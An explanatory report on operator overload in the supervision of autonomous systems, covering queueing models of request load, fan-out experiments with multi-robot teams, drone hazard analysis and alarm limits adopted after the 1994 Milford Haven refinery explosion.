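# Preventing operator overload from the requests of autonomous systems

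## What operator overload is and why it can be treated as a design hazard

Operator overload occurs when automated systems send people more requests than they can judge properly in the time they have. People then answer late, without thought, or not at all. The problem arises wherever a few people supervise many machines that mostly run by themselves. Examples include a remote pilot with a dozen aircraft, a refinery control room, and a programmer whose software agent keeps stopping for permission to run a command. Engineers can estimate the load before anyone uses the system, and they have several ways to lower it. Some safety researchers therefore look for the causes of overload in the system's design before looking at the operator.

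### Requests and the people who answer them

In this report, an operator is anyone who supervises automation and answers its requests, whatever their job title. A request is a message from an automated system that calls for a person's answer or action. This includes an alarm that somebody has to act on, but not a battery gauge that needs no action. An intervention is anything a person does to change, permit or stop the automation's action. An operator can intervene without being asked, for example by taking over a drone that is drifting towards a power line.

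Autonomous systems request help, confirmation or permission. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) gives examples of each from DroneResponse, a system in which several drones search a river for a drowning person. If two drones each detect a victim in a canyon where satellite positioning is poor, a person may have to help work out whether there is one victim or two. A drone whose image-recognition software finds a likely victim starts tracking at once and meanwhile asks a person to confirm the sighting. On a lower autonomy setting, the drone needs a person's permission before it starts tracking.

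The harm from a late answer depends on the type of request. When the request is for help, the task stalls or goes on badly until the operator answers. When the drone asks for confirmation, it keeps the victim in view while it waits, so a delay does little harm unless the sighting was false. When it asks for permission, the victim may drift out of sight before the answer comes. Turning a request for permission into a request for confirmation therefore removes much of the harm that a slow answer can do, even though the operator still receives the same number of messages.

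The opposite of overload is underload, a state in which operators have so little to do that their attention and skill decline. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025), a NASA paper on remote pilots who each manage several aircraft, cites earlier findings that performance falls when pilots are busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. By those figures, a designer would aim to keep pilots busy between 40% and 70% of the time, and cutting requests to the minimum would leave them with too little to do.

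### The request load

A simple formula gives the share of the operators' available time that incoming requests would take up:

load = N × r × s / c

Operator load is Nrs/c, where N is the number of machines, r is the number of requests each one sends per hour, s is the time in hours that one answer takes, and c is the number of operators. A backlog forms when the load exceeds 1. At a load of 1.1, a single operator receives 66 minutes of work every hour, so the backlog grows by six minutes of work an hour for as long as the load lasts.

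Long delays begin well before that point. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random, answering times vary at random around their mean, and one operator deals with one request at a time. The mean wait before the operator turns to a new request is then:

mean wait = s × load / (1 − load)

| Load | Mean wait, in answering times | Requests that find the operator free |
|---|---|---|
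| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 30% |
| 80% | 4 | 20% |
| 90% | 9 | 10% |
| 95% | 19 | 5% |

The fraction load / (1 − load) is the average number of requests ahead of a new one, counting the one in progress, and each takes one answering time on average. The fraction rises steeply near full load. Going from 80% to 90%, for example, adds one-eighth more requests but more than doubles the average wait. This happens because random arrivals come in clusters, and an operator cannot save idle time for a later cluster. The operator can clear the backlog only in the spare time after a cluster, and near full load there is hardly any.

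In a NASA simulation of air taxis over the San Francisco Bay Area, one pilot handled the calls to air traffic control for either four or twelve aircraft. With twelve, an exchange took 13.6 seconds on average. If each of the twelve aircraft needed ten calls an hour, calls would take up 45% of the pilot's time and the mean wait would be about 11 seconds. At twenty calls an hour, they would take up 91% of the pilot's time and the mean wait would grow nearly twelvefold, to more than two minutes.

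Saephan and Sadler call the model's assumptions "quite restrictive" but defend them for this task. Each aircraft makes its calls at fixed points along the route, yet a pilot whose aircraft are all at different points receives calls more or less at random. More regular arrivals or more uniform answering times would shorten the waits, but waits would still rise steeply near full load.

### What the formula leaves out

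Queueing arithmetic covers a small part of what makes supervision hard. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a study of networked military systems, list ten problems:

- information overload
- the choice of how much to automate
- automation that adapts to the operator's state
- decisions by dispersed teams
- complexity
- decision biases
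- the division of attention
- the supervision of the operators themselves
- trust in automation
- accountability

The list is unranked and its items overlap, and easing one problem can worsen another. For example, more automation generally lowers the workload in routine operation, but it can make the operator less aware of what is happening and slower to take over when something fails.

Several of these problems lengthen the real answering time. Switching between tasks takes time and reduces accuracy, and Cummings and colleagues cite an experiment in which merely considering a switch impaired performance. The operator must also regain situation awareness by working out what the machine was doing, what has changed and what will happen next. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added waiting times to a model of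 fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can handle. Predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, and loss of situation awareness was the main source of delay. Capacity still fell by 36% in a highly automated system where the operator dealt only with exceptions.

The formula also treats requests as independent, but they are not independent in an emergency. One lost radio link can make twelve drones send a request in the same second. If each answer takes a minute, the last drone waits eleven minutes, even if the load averaged over the day is 10%. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, hundreds of alarms reached the control room in a very short time. Cummings and colleagues write that the operators fixed on several wrong explanations and ignored some of the information that did not fit. For similar reasons, a NASA working group has suggested that a remote pilot's workload depends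 on how many exceptions a person must handle, not on the number of aircraft as such.

Finally, the formula does not distinguish careless answers from careful ones. Operators under pressure can shorten s by reading less, so the queue appears under control even though they are no longer exercising judgement. One form of this is automation bias, in which a person accepts the computer's solution without looking for evidence against it. Anyone who monitors only response times will miss the problem and may record the faster answers as an improvement.

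### Four means of control

Organisations can act on the load through doctrine, training, software and architecture, and each works on a different part of the problem.

Doctrine is an organisation's standing rules on who decides what, when a machine must ask a person, and what happens if nobody answers. In the DroneResponse river search, a drone commander checks each sighting first, and the incident commander, who has a rescue boat to direct, hears only about those that pass. Training makes answers faster and better. A drone commander who has practised on half-hidden shapes in water will know sooner when to send the drone round for another angle. But training can only help so much, because people's attention and memory are limited. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, point out that these limits will stay the same while autonomous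 vehicles improve vastly.

Software decides which events become requests and in what order they appear. A confidence threshold keeps weak sightings off the screen but causes some victims to be missed. Grouping merges several drones' reports of one object into one question. Ranking changes which requests wait but doesn't reduce the load. The software can also respond to the operator. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) proposes an alert system that changes the type and frequency of alerts when human response times begin to lag. However, Cook and Smallman, drawing on earlier research, point out that automation that watches other automation is another system somebody has to monitor.

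Architecture is the division of decisions, fallbacks and communication among machines and people. A fallback is what a system does when no human answers in time. When a DroneResponse drone runs low on battery, the system raises an alert and eventually sends the drone back to its launch point, so an unanswered alert does not lead to a crash. Architecture also covers how operators share the work. If two operators each handle a separate group of drones at a load of 80%, the mean wait in each queue is four times the mean time to answer a request. If they share a single queue, the same model gives a mean wait of 1.8 answering times, with no change in how fast they work or how many requests arrive. In practice the gain is smaller, because each operator now meets unfamiliar drones and needs longer to understand them.

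### The argument for a design hazard

*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) adopts a safety-engineering definition of "hazard": a system state that will lead to a loss if it coincides with the worst environmental conditions. Operator overload fits this definition because a long queue of unanswered requests is harmless until one of them is urgent.

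The first of three reasons to treat operator overload as a design hazard is that designers set the request rate. The operator of a search drone does not choose its confidence threshold or the number of drones on the console, and often cannot change how much the drone may do without asking. Three of the four terms in the load formula are fixed before the shift begins, and the fourth, answering time, depends largely on the interface.

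The failure is also predictable, at least in outline. Cummings and colleagues report an experiment in which operators redirected simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both a slow and a fast tempo. They add that the exact saturation point is hard to predict because it depends on the task, the level of automation, the tempo, and the operator's training and experience. A designer can therefore know that a limit exists and roughly where to test for it, but cannot calculate it from a formula.

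Third, habituation stays hidden until a dangerous request arrives. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, an operator who approves every request unread is right 999 times, and for most of that run their record looks the same as a careful operator's. A 1999 experiment described by Cummings and colleagues found a similar pattern. A reliable automated monitoring aid improved people's performance, but when the aid missed an event or recommended the wrong action, error rates rose significantly, even though participants had access to reliable evidence of the mistake. An organisation that waits for operators to show signs of failing will therefore often see the first sign in an accident.

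If overload is a hazard, the usual order of safety measures applies to it. Engineers first try to remove a hazard by design. If they cannot, they reduce it, then add protective devices, then warnings, and finally rely on procedures and training, which work only if a person does the right thing every time. For requests, designers would first let the machine handle decisions where a mistake would be small and reversible. They would then cut the remaining requests with thresholds and grouping, provide a safe fallback for those that go unanswered, warn the team when the queue is growing, and train people for what is left. Many organisations start with training because the system is already in place and training is the only part they can still change. Johnson and colleagues make the related point that safety features are most effective when designers build them in early.

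### Staffing, discipline and the loss of oversight

A manager can object that the remedy for too much work is more workers and higher standards. The formula partly supports this, since doubling c halves the load. There is also evidence for higher standards. In a 2000 flight-simulation experiment, also described by Cummings and colleagues, participants who had to justify their strategies and results showed less automation bias and performed better overall.

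Adding staff helps less in the middle of a surge in workload. In 1998, two Boeing 737s over Australia were on course to conflict at 37,000 feet. An air traffic controller and a supervisor noticed this 90 minutes ahead and marked it for later action. Traffic grew, a third controller joined them, and all three overlooked the conflict until one of the aircraft alerted them at the last minute. The third controller had been trying to build a picture of the traffic while dealing with whatever seemed to need attention. New team members also need equipment and training in advance, and people in groups tend to feel less responsible for the result. A warning may also just distract an operator who has already fallen behind.

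The objection about oversight is harder to answer. Each time a designer removes a request, operators lose a chance to refuse. Sheridan, one of the founders of research on supervisory control, warned in 1996 against "blissfully trusting the technology" and giving up responsibility for one's own actions. Operators who are rarely asked anything may come to feel that the machine is in charge. On this view, keeping people in command requires a heavy load of requests, and an organisation should pay for enough operators to handle it.

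Whether a request should be removed depends partly on whether operators consider it before answering. Permission given without reading the request protects no one, and it leaves a record of human approval that may mislead investigators and managers. Removing such a request loses little oversight, but much is lost if a person would sometimes have refused it for good reason. The refusal rate cannot distinguish these cases, because operators who refuse almost nothing may be supervising an excellent machine or may have stopped reading. The argument for removing requests by design is sound where the machine's default is safe and reversible. Where a wrong action would be grave and irreversible, the case for keeping the request and paying for enough people to consider it is much stronger. Treating overload as a design hazard does not rule out hiring, since the number of operators is also a design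 decision.

### Hazard analysis for people who supervise drones

In *Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems*, Vierhauser, Islam and colleagues (2021) apply formal hazard analysis to small drones, where one person now often supervises several aircraft. They observe that traditional safety analysis concentrates on the machine and pays little attention to hazards that involve its users. They worked from known system hazards to the points where a person interacts with the drone, and arranged the results as hazard trees, branching diagrams that developers can reuse across projects. They then checked the trees against recent incidents reported by the media and regulators, and asked six domain experts to use them on sample missions. The trees covered a wide variety of uses and helped the experts think of hazards. Neither test could show that the method prevents accidents,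 and incidents that reach the press are a selective sample.

Johnson and colleagues address overload more directly. They studied a general model of a system in which software draws up plans for several drones and an operator approves or rejects each plan. Their method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats safety as a control problem, so an analyst can use it to find dangers even when no component has broken. The analyst names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could cause them, maps who controls what, and asks how each command could do harm if it is not given, is given, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or too short a time. For the command "approve", the relevant dangers are that the operator withholds approval from a good plan, approves a bad one, or approves a plan so late that it no longer fits the situation.

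The full analysis produced 130 scenarios, several of which describe overload that isn't caused by a careless operator. In one, the software revises its plan so often that the operator can never finish checking a version before the next one replaces it. In another, a plan becomes urgent after it reaches the operator, but nothing on the screen shows this. The resulting design rules require that the system never enter a state in which constant updates shut the operator out, and that it alert the operator when a task becomes time-critical. An alert is itself another message, and the method requires analysts to examine each change for new hazards. Because the model is abstract, the scenarios show how approval can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

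*HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2023) describes a test flight in spring 2023 in which one of the team's autonomous drones crossed its geofence, the virtual boundary of its permitted area, left its route and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. The supervising pilot had not set what the drone should do at the boundary, had left the throttle in the wrong position, lost track of the flight and reacted too late. The team still calls blaming the operator "very shortsighted". A check before take-off, for example, could have caught the missing setting. None of the pilot's errors involved a flood of requests, so the incident is evidence for treating operator error as a design problem in general, not for treating overload that way in particular.

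The team responded by testing the design against many human mistakes. HIFuzz borrows from fuzz testing, in which programmers feed a program large numbers of altered inputs to see what breaks. Simulated people first make many different mistakes with simulated drones. Real people then repeat some of these tests in the simulator, and the tests that pass go on to real flights, which add sun glare and real danger. The same sequence would suit overload, because a simulator can easily vary the number and timing of requests, but only tests with people can show when operators stop reading them.

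## How many robots one person can handle: experiments from Brigham Young University onward

In the early 2000s, researchers at Brigham Young University developed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one operator can handle at once, mainly with search robots in mind. They wanted to estimate how many more robots one person could handle with better robots or a better screen, without testing every possible team size. They based the estimate on neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot works acceptably without human attention, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator needs to get it working acceptably again.

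### The fan-out formula

Suppose a search robot works alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of an operator's time. Once the operator has dealt with it, there are 60 seconds to spend on other robots, enough for four interactions of 15 seconds each. After the fourth, the first robot is due again. The operator can therefore handle those four robots and the original one:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1 = 60 / 15 + 1 = 5

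Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* reaches the same formula through a robot's attention demand, the share of the operator's time it takes up. Here that share is 15 seconds in every 75, or 20%, so five robots take up all of the operator's time. Fan-out is the team size at which the request load reaches 1.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, extend the reasoning to teams of different kinds of robots. A team is feasible only if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others, so one robot with a short neglect time can make the whole team infeasible. If the fifth robot in the example can work alone for only 20 seconds, it will stand idle for part of the minute the operator needs to attend to the other four.

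The formula assumes that robots come due one at a time. In practice two may need help at once, and one of them has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell, whose work on waiting came up in the previous section, added waiting time (WT) to the denominator:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With five seconds of waiting, the example gives 60 / 20 + 1, or four robots instead of five.

Waiting time depends on the size of the team. The table below applies a standard queueing model to the robots in the example. Both times vary at random around their averages of 60 and 15 seconds, and one operator helps the robots in the order they stop.

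| Robots in the team | Mean wait for the operator | Average number running unattended | Fan-out by the formula with that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 seconds | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 12 seconds | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 19 seconds | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The fifth robot still adds to the work done, though less than the fourth did. Yet the formula gives a fan-out below three for a team of five. The formula treats the time a robot waits as time taken from the operator, but in this model the operator spends all of that time helping other robots. A designer who measures waiting in a large team will therefore tend to underestimate fan-out.

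### Olsen and Wood's robot races

Neglect time proved hard to measure. In their 2004 paper *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood describe first trying to measure it by placing simulated robots at random points in a maze, giving them random goals and timing how long they ran before getting stuck. These times were much longer than users actually left robots alone. Users saw dead ends coming and steered away early. They also set short, safe goals because they did not trust the robots to get round small obstacles.

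Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time (AT), which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Unlike neglect time, it includes any time when the robot is working while the user watches or instructs it. If O is the share of interaction time during which the robot keeps working, then:

AT = O × IT + NT

They define fan-out as AT / IT, which equals O + NT / IT. A car moves while its driver steers, so O is 1 and fan-out matches the earlier formula. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, so O is 0 and fan-out is one lower. For the robots in the example, fan-out is 5 in the first case and 4 in the second.

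In the main experiments, users searched a simulated maze for hidden targets by dragging a goal marker for each robot across the screen. They used the same interface for three types of robot. The simple robot drove straight towards its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The bouncing robot bounced off obstacles as long as it could get closer to its goal. The planning robot could detect obstacles within a certain radius and find a path around them.

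Olsen and Wood first paid students to take part, but some made little effort, so the researchers organised races with cash prizes. In each contest, eight people ran eight races. Every racer had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured fan-out as the average number in motion.

| Robot | Share of maze with obstacles | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
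| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bouncing | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

Interaction effort is activity time divided by fan-out. Olsen and Wood used it in place of interaction time, which they could not observe because users spend most of it thinking. If the fan-out equation holds, effort should depend on the interface and be the same for all three robots. Effort stayed near 3 while fan-out varied sixfold, and the differences in effort between robots were not statistically significant.

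This is weaker support for the equation than it seems. A general rule of queueing theory is that the average number of robots in motion equals the rate of commands multiplied by the average time each command keeps a robot moving, so activity time divided by fan-out is roughly the average time between commands. The races show that people gave commands at about the same pace whichever robot they had, but not what limited that pace or how long a person needs to understand a robot's situation.

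Interaction effort did change in two further contests. When a lower screen resolution forced users to scroll around the maze, it rose by 46% for simple robots and by about 25% for the others. When Olsen and Wood varied the speed of bouncing robots, fan-out fell from 4.44 at the slowest speed to 1.62 at the fastest, and interaction effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. They attribute the drop in effort to people spending less time monitoring robots and switching between them when fewer are active. If so, interaction time grows with team size, and a figure measured with one or two robots will lead to an overestimate of fan-out for a team of ten.

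### Neglect curves and team predictions

Crandall and colleagues found a way to measure neglect with only one or two robots. Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes. Whenever a student finished with a robot, the software locked it for a set time, between 5 and 60 seconds, and gave the student a second robot or arithmetic problems. The researchers scored each robot's progress towards the goal from moment to moment, as a fraction of the maximum possible at top speed.

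Averaging these scores produced two curves, one showing how performance declined during neglect and one showing how it recovered once the operator returned. The designer chooses the lowest acceptable performance and reads neglect time and interaction time from the curves. A fan-out figure therefore means little without that minimum, since a designer who accepts slower robots can assign more of them to each operator.

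The students controlled the robot in one of three ways: steering with a joystick, telling it what to do at the next junction, or setting a series of waypoints for it to follow. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots with waypoints still performed at about 40% of capacity, while those controlled in the other two ways were at or near zero. A smaller test used a real robot in a condemned building, eight students who had driven it before, and the game Tetris as the distraction. Performance with waypoints again held up better under neglect, but junction-by-junction instructions now gave better performance while the operator was paying attention. The real robot located itself imprecisely, so a waypoint on the map did not always match the right place in the building.

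Crandall and colleagues then tested whether such curves could predict a team's performance. They measured 13 people using two control methods and used the results to calculate how long three robots would take to collect nine goals in a maze. Another 24 people then did the task using four combinations of the two methods, in mazes of three levels of difficulty. Predicted and observed times were close in the easiest mazes, although the data were not statistically significant. The predicted ranking of the teams nearly matched the observed one.

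In harder mazes, teams made up mostly of the less autonomous robots finished much faster than predicted. Their operators had stationed robots in different regions, waited for a goal to appear near one of them, and ignored any robot with no goal nearby. The model had predicted that two robots would do as well as three for these teams, so it identified the cases in which operators were overloaded, even though it got their completion times wrong.

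### Design changes that raise fan-out

Better sensing and planning lengthen neglect time. In the races with fewer obstacles, each command kept a planning robot active almost five times as long as a simple robot. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, as Olsen and Goodrich point out, but a slower robot takes longer to reach its target. Greater autonomy can even take more attention than it saves. In their example, a robot that reasons from instructions in formal logic might run unattended for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator has less free time than before.

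Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: deciding which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. With several robots, entering the command takes little of this time. Faster controls therefore help less than a screen that shows the whole map, a reminder of the robot's last goal, or a robot that can solve more of the problem itself.

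Failed robots wait less time for help when they report their own faults. Lewis, Chien and colleagues, in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, had 30 people search a simulated building for victims with six robots, which sometimes got stuck. Without alarms, failed robots waited a total of 1,210 seconds per session before the operator turned to them. A panel that listed every fault cut this to 933 seconds, but people with the panel found no more victims and searched no more of the building than those without alarms.

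### When people and robots depart from the model

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) compared several ways of calculating fan-out with an observed limit. Twelve people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze. For each object they also had to find a city on a map, a substitute for identifying things in camera images. After eight minutes a simulated explosion destroyed the maze and any robots still inside.

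The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six and eight also lost more robots than teams of two and four. The best size was therefore between four and six, depending on how much a robot was worth compared with an object.

No method predicted this range consistently. Interaction time hardly changed as teams grew, but neglect time rose sharply. People with two robots had time to spare and kept adjusting their routes, which cut each period of neglect short. People with eight robots usually left them alone until they arrived, and sent them deeper into the maze. As a result, the original formula gave a higher fan-out when the measurements came from larger teams. It reached the observed range only with data from teams of six or eight. Adding waiting time to the formula made the estimates steadier but too low.

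This makes it hard to plan a large fleet from a small trial, because the trial measures how closely people watch robots when they have little else to do. Crandall and Cummings had more success with a simulation that also included how operators chose between robots, but its predictions too became less accurate the further the team size was from the one measured.

Operators divide their attention unevenly, so it matters which robot they choose to help. Crandall and Cummings estimated which robot would have been best to help at each moment, and participants picked that robot less often as the team grew. The fan-out formula does not account for such mistakes, although an operator with enough time for every robot may still leave the most urgent one until last.

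The formula also assumes that robots are independent, meaning that none can do another's job or affect its results. Two robots pushing the same box are not independent, because the box turns or stops if the operator neglects either one. The operator has to keep returning to both, even though each might be able to run alone for a minute. Dependence can also reduce the operator's work. The operators who stationed robots around the maze could ignore some of them only because any robot could collect any goal.

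The model also may not fit robot swarms, whose members react to one another. In some swarms, delaying the operator's input may improve performance, an effect Sycara (2016) calls "neglect benevolence". The usual method of finding neglect time fails for these swarms because it measures how long neglect can last before performance becomes too poor.

### The robot's ability and the operator's estimate of it

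The maze experiments suggest that neglect time reflects both a property of the robot and a habit of the operator. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) divides it into how long a robot can work by itself and how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate.

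With the robots from the first example, an error in either direction does harm. An operator who returns to each robot after 30 seconds, when it could have run for 60, can handle only three robots instead of five. An operator who expects each robot to run for 90 seconds leaves it idle for 30 seconds in every round, so a team of five averages about 3.6 working robots, counting the one the operator is helping. More autonomy does not help the first operator unless that person also learns to trust it. Training, or a display of how long each robot can continue, might help both operators.

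Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025), in *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed*, describe simulations that record both how long a player expects a robot to work alone and the true time. Players direct robots to find keys and open locks in an "escape room". They make each estimate while dealing with the robot, and the simulation calculates the true time from the distance and the robot's speed. A second version adds walls and traffic, which make the true time partly an estimate, because nobody knows whether a robot would have had to change its route if the player had not interrupted it.

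In *Fan-Out Revisited*, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out, and the new one came closer to what people achieved. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirms the improvement in a less predictable setting. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reports significantly more accurate predictions across three experiments. Older models can also underestimate fan-out, as the formula with waiting time did in Crandall and Cummings's maze. The direction of the error seems to depend on the task and the team measured.

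Perkins also extends the model to operators who command robots in groups, as they must at the scale of DARPA's OFFSET exercises, which used more than 100 robots. One command to a group of ten replaces ten separate interactions, but the operator sees less of what each robot is doing and has less control over it.

### Operators who share a pool of robots

An operator at the fan-out limit has no time left to deal with unexpected events. One remedy is to let several operators share responsibility for the same robots. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo tested this in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (2010) with 48 people in a simulated search for explosives. Sixteen worked alone and the rest in pairs. Half the individuals and half the pairs had six bomb-sniffing robots, which needed close control. The others had those six plus eight mine-sweeping robots, which could search an area by themselves. A "commander" sent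 questions through a chat window every 12 or 13 seconds, and the researchers used the number of answers to gauge how much attention people had to spare.

Each person in a pair controlled over 35% fewer robots than a person working alone. Among people who controlled both kinds of robot, those in pairs answered 42% more questions and reported 27% less time pressure than those working alone. Whetten and colleagues interpret this as a sign of spare capacity.

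The spare capacity did little to improve results. With both kinds of robot, a pair found about 31 mines on average and a single operator found 28. The researchers attributed the small difference to most mines being near the entrances to buildings and the rest being harder to find. With bomb-sniffers alone, a pair found about seven bombs and a single operator found five. That search covered only five buildings, and extra active robots made little difference. The experiment shows that sharing can lower the workload, but it gives little evidence that sharing improves results.

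Pairs in which one partner took charge of most of the mine-sweepers tended to find more mines (a correlation of 0.89). No such relation appeared for bombs. Nobody had assigned the roles, so capable pairs may simply have been more likely to divide the work this way.

Whetten and colleagues then used a computer simulation to test what spare capacity could achieve in a less restrictive task. A simulated robot's performance improves while its operator attends to it and declines during neglect. An operator with spare time can return before performance falls to the minimum standard, and so keep it well above that level. When robots needed attention 10% of the time, the fan-out formula allowed ten per operator, but total performance was highest with five. Two operators with five robots each also outperformed one operator with ten, even after a 20% deduction for communication overhead.

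The exact optimum depends on the simulation's assumptions, and the comparison gives the shared team twice the staff. The results still show a weakness in using fan-out as a target. Fan-out measures how many robots one person can keep above a minimum level of performance, but fewer robots, supervised well, may get more done.

### Software that chooses the next robot

Another remedy keeps the number of operators the same and lets software decide which robot gets their attention. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, trained such software by having a person supervise a few robots and choose which one to steer. The software learns from these choices to give higher scores to situations in which the person would step in. In a larger fleet, it scores every robot and gives the person control of the one with the highest score.

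The method relies on people choosing well when they can monitor every robot, which they do less well as the team grows. The method helped twelve participants in a simulated navigation task, and the researchers also demonstrated it on real mobile robots. Because the software imitates the operator, it will also reproduce any poor habits the operator shows with a small team.

*Fleet-DAgger*, by Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), deals with several supervisors. The software gives each robot a priority score and assigns the available supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. The supervisors' corrections then serve as training data for the whole fleet, so robots should need less help over time. In tests with 100 simulated robots, the best version achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as the alternatives. Trained control programs took the place of human supervisors,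 so the figure leaves out the time people lose switching between robots. A physical test used four robot arms and two remote supervisors.

Experiments by Lewis and colleagues suggest that this omission matters. Besides the full list of faults, they tested a display that showed only the oldest fault and hid the rest until the operator dealt with it. Robots with a victim in view waited a total of 1,548 seconds for attention with the single-fault display, compared with 1,303 seconds with the full list. In theory, the order of repairs should have made no difference, because all the faults took about equally long to fix.

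In a second experiment, 30 people supervised eight robots with four kinds of fault, some of which took longer to fix than others. Showing the quickest repair first brought no significant gain over the full list in victims found or in the time that faults waited, although it should clear the most faults. People using the full list missed 15 victims who had appeared on camera, compared with 13 when the software showed the quickest repair and 11 when it showed the oldest fault. But the oldest-fault display led to more false sightings.

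Lewis and colleagues suggest that people may switch between tasks more efficiently when they choose the switch themselves. For example, an operator who is about to mark a victim on the map can finish before turning to a stuck robot. The single-fault displays also withheld information, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of being directed from the effect of seeing less. A display that ranks the robots but still shows all of them would keep that information available and let the operator overrule the ranking.

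## Alarm limits in process plants after the Milford Haven explosion

Fan-out limits the number of machines one operator supervises. Refineries, chemical works and power stations instead limit the number of requests, because a plant can have thousands of alarms and only a few people in the control room. The guidance plants generally accept is that one operator should receive an average of about one or two alarms every ten minutes, and no more than ten in that time when something goes wrong. These figures stem from a 1994 explosion at a Welsh refinery and a survey of other plants.

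### Why an alarm is a request

A control system produces many messages, and most need no answer. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, reserves the word "alarm" for a signal of a problem that requires operator action, and *Chemical Engineering Progress* (2017) adds that the response must be timely. The control room needs an alarm if a pump stops and a tank will overflow in 15 minutes, but a log entry is enough when a standby pump starts as planned. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, also calls for every alarm to have a defined response and enough time to carry it out.

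In practice, many alarms do not fit this definition. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* cites a 1983 study by Kragt and Bonten in which only 7% of alarms led to any action. Unless the operators were ignoring many real problems, most of the other alarms conveyed information but were presented as requests for action.

### The explosion at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire in the crude distillation unit of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven. Operators shut that unit down but kept running the fluid catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The storm had disturbed that unit too, and HSE's 1997 investigation report traces the explosion to events there over the next five hours.

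A valve at the outlet of the debutaniser, a column that separates butane and lighter gases from petrol, had stuck shut, but the control screens showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in until the column was full. The liquid could then leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, where the refinery burns waste gas. It overfilled a drum that collects liquid before the flare and entered a corroded outlet pipe, which broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded at 1.23 pm, injuring 26 people, none of them seriously.

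In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. Process Engineering's *Managing alarms to eliminate overload* (2002) reports that 87% of the alarms had "high" priority, so the operators could not use priority to pick out the few that mattered. Their screens also lacked an overview of the process, such as a comparison of the flows into and out of the column, that could have revealed the trapped liquid.

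Several causes lay outside the alarm system. The valve had failed, and its position signal was wrong. The refinery had modified the flare drum's pumping system without fully assessing the change, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would not have corrected any of these faults, but they might have given the operators time to notice the stuck valve.

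HSE recommended that plants make safety-critical alarms easy to distinguish and limit alarms to the number an operator can monitor. It also recommended that a plant's safety should not ultimately depend on an operator's response to an alarm. Even in a well-designed system, according to HSE's *Control systems*, HSE typically assumes a one-in-ten chance that an operator fails to take the correct action, and one in a hundred at best. If ten alarms each need a correct action and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 65% at the typical rate. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) warns that safety studies often use the one-in-ten figure without evidence that it holds at the plant in question.

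### From a survey to a numerical limit

HSE also commissioned a survey of chemical and power plants. *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1997) reported significant shortcomings at a number of the plants visited. *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) provided performance data, exercises to improve installed alarm systems, and advice on buying new ones. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the full HSE report concluded that the problems at the Texaco refinery were widespread and preventable.

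Accounts of the survey's alarm rates differ. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives five alarms per ten minutes, while Atkinson cites the same research for an industry average of two to four. Both rates are well above the later target.

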